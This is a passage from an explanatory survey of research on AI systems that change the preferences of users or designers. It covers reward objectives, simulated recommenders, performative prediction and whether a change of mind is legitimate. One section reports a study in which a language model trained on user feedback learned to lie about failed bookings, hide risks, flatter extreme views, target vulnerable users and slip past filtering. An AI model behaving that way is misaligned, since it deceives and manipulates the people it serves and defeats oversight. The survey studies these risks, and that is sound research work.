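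If we treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the world, we still have to decide which of his evaluations to use. The usual scoring method already makes that choice by judging each step by the evaluation he has at that step.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects, so it covers the recommender's agent, which gains nothing when the designers change their minds.

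### Whose evaluation should count

The paper compares eight objectives. The table shows what a system would do under each one in Bob's case and three others:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would be unhappy and dislike it.
- A user finds clickbait rewarding at first but then loses trust in the recommendations.
- Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges.

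| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Shows Bob conspiracies | Pushes Derek into poetry | Serves clickbait | Nudges Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | yes | no | only at the last step | yes |
| Final | The person's at the end | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Initial | The person's at the start | no | yes | yes | no |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the system | no | yes | yes | no |
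| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | no | no | no | no |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | no | yes | yes | no |
| Privileged | One that the designer selects | depends | depends | depends | depends |
| ParetoUD | All of them, compared with doing nothing | no | no | no | no |

The real-time and final objectives create the most obvious incentives to influence people. If Bob's evaluation at each moment sets the reward, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while doing nothing earns 30. Over two steps, converting him earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the incentive appears only over longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for settings with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if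 the average reward afterward can exceed the best average without the change.

A short horizon is not a reliable remedy, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and its harm appears only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The real-time objective needs ratings that are comparable between a person's past and future selves, and it isn't clear how anyone would obtain them. One could defend the objective by arguing that the natural Bob would rate becoming a conspiracy theorist lower than −100 if it were really so bad. But the believer could then raise his own ratings, and each could keep adjusting his numbers to outweigh the other's.

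Evaluating everything by the initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designer learns his reward function, the system will keep him believing in them. Asking him again later may not help, since he will say he wants to stay as he is. Following the initial preferences can also cause change, as when the system pushes Derek into a life he wants now but will later dislike.

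The constrained objective avoids all the harmful influence in the table but also leaves Diana on the sofa. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is less strict in principle. It allows a policy π only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as well as doing nothing:

expected reward of π by R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing by R_θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. When those versions disagree as strongly as Bob's or Diana's do, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

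The same "no worse than nothing" test is permissive when applied to the recommender. The balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5) passes because it beats the starting state for every weight on well-being from 0 to 1, and the final state of the five-round run fails for the original weight. But the state (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0.25), in which well-being has almost disappeared, also passes because it is worth as much as the starting state under the original weights. The test can therefore rule out a useful nudge in one setting and permit a large loss of potential value in another.

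### Measuring shifts in a simulated recommender

Designers who want to limit such influence must first predict it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated interaction histories of ten steps each. The network learned to infer users' preferences from their choices and to predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

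The simulated users' tastes were points on a circle and started close together. In some regions of the circle users chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The researchers trained some recommenders to maximize immediate engagement and others, by reinforcement learning, to maximize it over time. Penalized versions also received credit for choices that would have appealed to the user's initial preferences, and to the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated users:

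| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender scores best on the only measure that an ordinary platform would record, but the choices it led users to make had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The five-round example shows the same pattern, but here the system has an incentive to produce it.

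The penalty reversed the result but reduced current engagement by 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the penalized systems trained on the same measures the researchers then used to judge them.

A platform would not be able to observe its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the training with their learned model of the users. The sum of the three measures was still higher with the penalty (15.52) than without it (3.36). The learned model's estimate of the sum for the unpenalized recommender was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

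All of these results come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that shifting preferences would benefit the agent. Their method also needs a model of how people choose, although it tolerated some error in that model. They list only two kinds of shift as safe, so the penalty also discourages harmless or beneficial shifts.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a loop closer to repeated revision. In each iteration, simulated users gave a language model positive or negative ratings, the researchers trained the model on those ratings, and the new version went back to the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few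 iterations:

- When users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to try it.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree even with extreme views.

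The third case comes closest to an agent changing what the overseer wants. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model benefited from a choice it had helped bring about. The researchers concede this set-up is unrealistic. The other cases mainly show a model exploiting feedback that was already flawed.

In the first setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize those users from their background and gave them that encouragement, while treating everyone else appropriately. This behavior would barely show in averages over all users. The trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

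Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

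The experiments show that collecting fresh feedback in every round gives no protection when the model can influence that feedback. The users were all simulated and did not carry lasting changes from one conversation to the next, so the experiments did not measure how far such training would shift people's preferences over months.

### When repeated refitting settles down

Whether such a loop settles at all is the subject of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. (Here θ describes the model, not a person's cognitive state.) In each round, the bank fits the model that would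 have the lowest average loss on the data its previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes the average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A model is *stable* if refitting returns the same model. Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where

- ε limits how far the data move per unit of change in the model,
- γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and
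- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model.

Under these conditions, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

Without the condition, refitting can go on forever. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Refitting then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that refitting is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the assumptions fails.

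A stable model also need not have the lowest loss. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a biased coin, and stronger predictions make the coin more biased. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a response of 0.2, refitting from zero gives the parameters 0, 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to 0.25, where the loss is 0.1875. A parameter of 0.333 has a lower loss, 0.1833, because exaggerated predictions make the coin easier to predict. Lower loss is better for the predictor, but if the coin stands for a person, it may not be better for that person. The long-term recommender in the 2022 experiment likewise did well by making people more predictable.

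Stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, but the stable model can also be the worst one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses the loss −βθz + γθ²/2, where the data point z equals εθ. Let β and γ be 1, ε be 0.75 and θ lie between −1 and 1. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the loss a model actually causes is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. With this loss function, the stable model is the worst one whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues conclude that designers should model how the data respond instead of refitting until the model stops changing.

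The recommender's designers face a similar loop. Suppose they can now list all four attributes with their exact current weights, and the agent reaches the best state for those weights in every round. It first delivers (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20 by the original weights. With well-being at 5 instead of 6.78, the designers' weight on it falls to 0.54, and well-being falls to 2.99 in the next state. In the two rounds after that, well-being falls to 1.12 and then 0.16. Over these three rounds, utility by the original weights drops from 20 to 19.52, 18.33 and then 17.48. The only stable weight on well-being is 0, so a complete and accurate objective leads to the same end as A + B did.

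A weaker response is much less harmful. If each unit of lost well-being lowered the weight by only 0.05, the same process would settle at a weight of 0.89 and a well-being of 4.57. That state is worth 19.98 by the original weights, almost the maximum. As in performative prediction, the outcome depends on how strongly the agent's actions change the overseer's standard.

### When a change of mind is legitimate

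It may be a mistake to count every such change as a loss, because the original weights may have been wrong. People learn what they value partly by living with the results, and teachers and therapists would be of little use if they didn't change their students and patients. Designers who gave a well-being score a heavy weight might discover that it measured something trivial. The fall in its weight would then be a correction, because the original figure of 17.56 was mistaken.

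Sometimes the underlying preferences don't change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers most. A recommender that held the person to their first choices would be treating early guesses about what they like as their actual preferences.

The two kinds of change can look identical. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same structure and numbers as Bob's. The natural Bob and the tired Diana both object to the system's action, and both approve of it afterwards. Most people would probably want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, although respect for her autonomy is a reason not to. No rule that uses only the states, rewards and transitions can treat the two cases differently. More information about each case might distinguish them, but somebody would still have to judge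 which information matters.

One could require that the agent's actions reveal preferences without shaping them, as in an uninfluenceable learning process. The thriller fan passes this test and Bob fails it, but Diana fails it too. Another test is to undo the change in the world. If the designers restored well-being for a while and their weight on it returned, they had probably got used to its absence, whereas a change caused by a discovery should last. But Diana's enthusiasm also fades when the nudges stop, so this test would count against exercise too.

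The designers could also keep a record of their original weights and stop before any round that would lower utility by either the original or the new weights. In the five-round example, they would stop after round 2, with a utility of 19.47 by the original weights. But if they had really learned that well-being is worth nothing, this rule would keep them at a state worth 14.78 by the corrected weights, when they could have reached 17.32.
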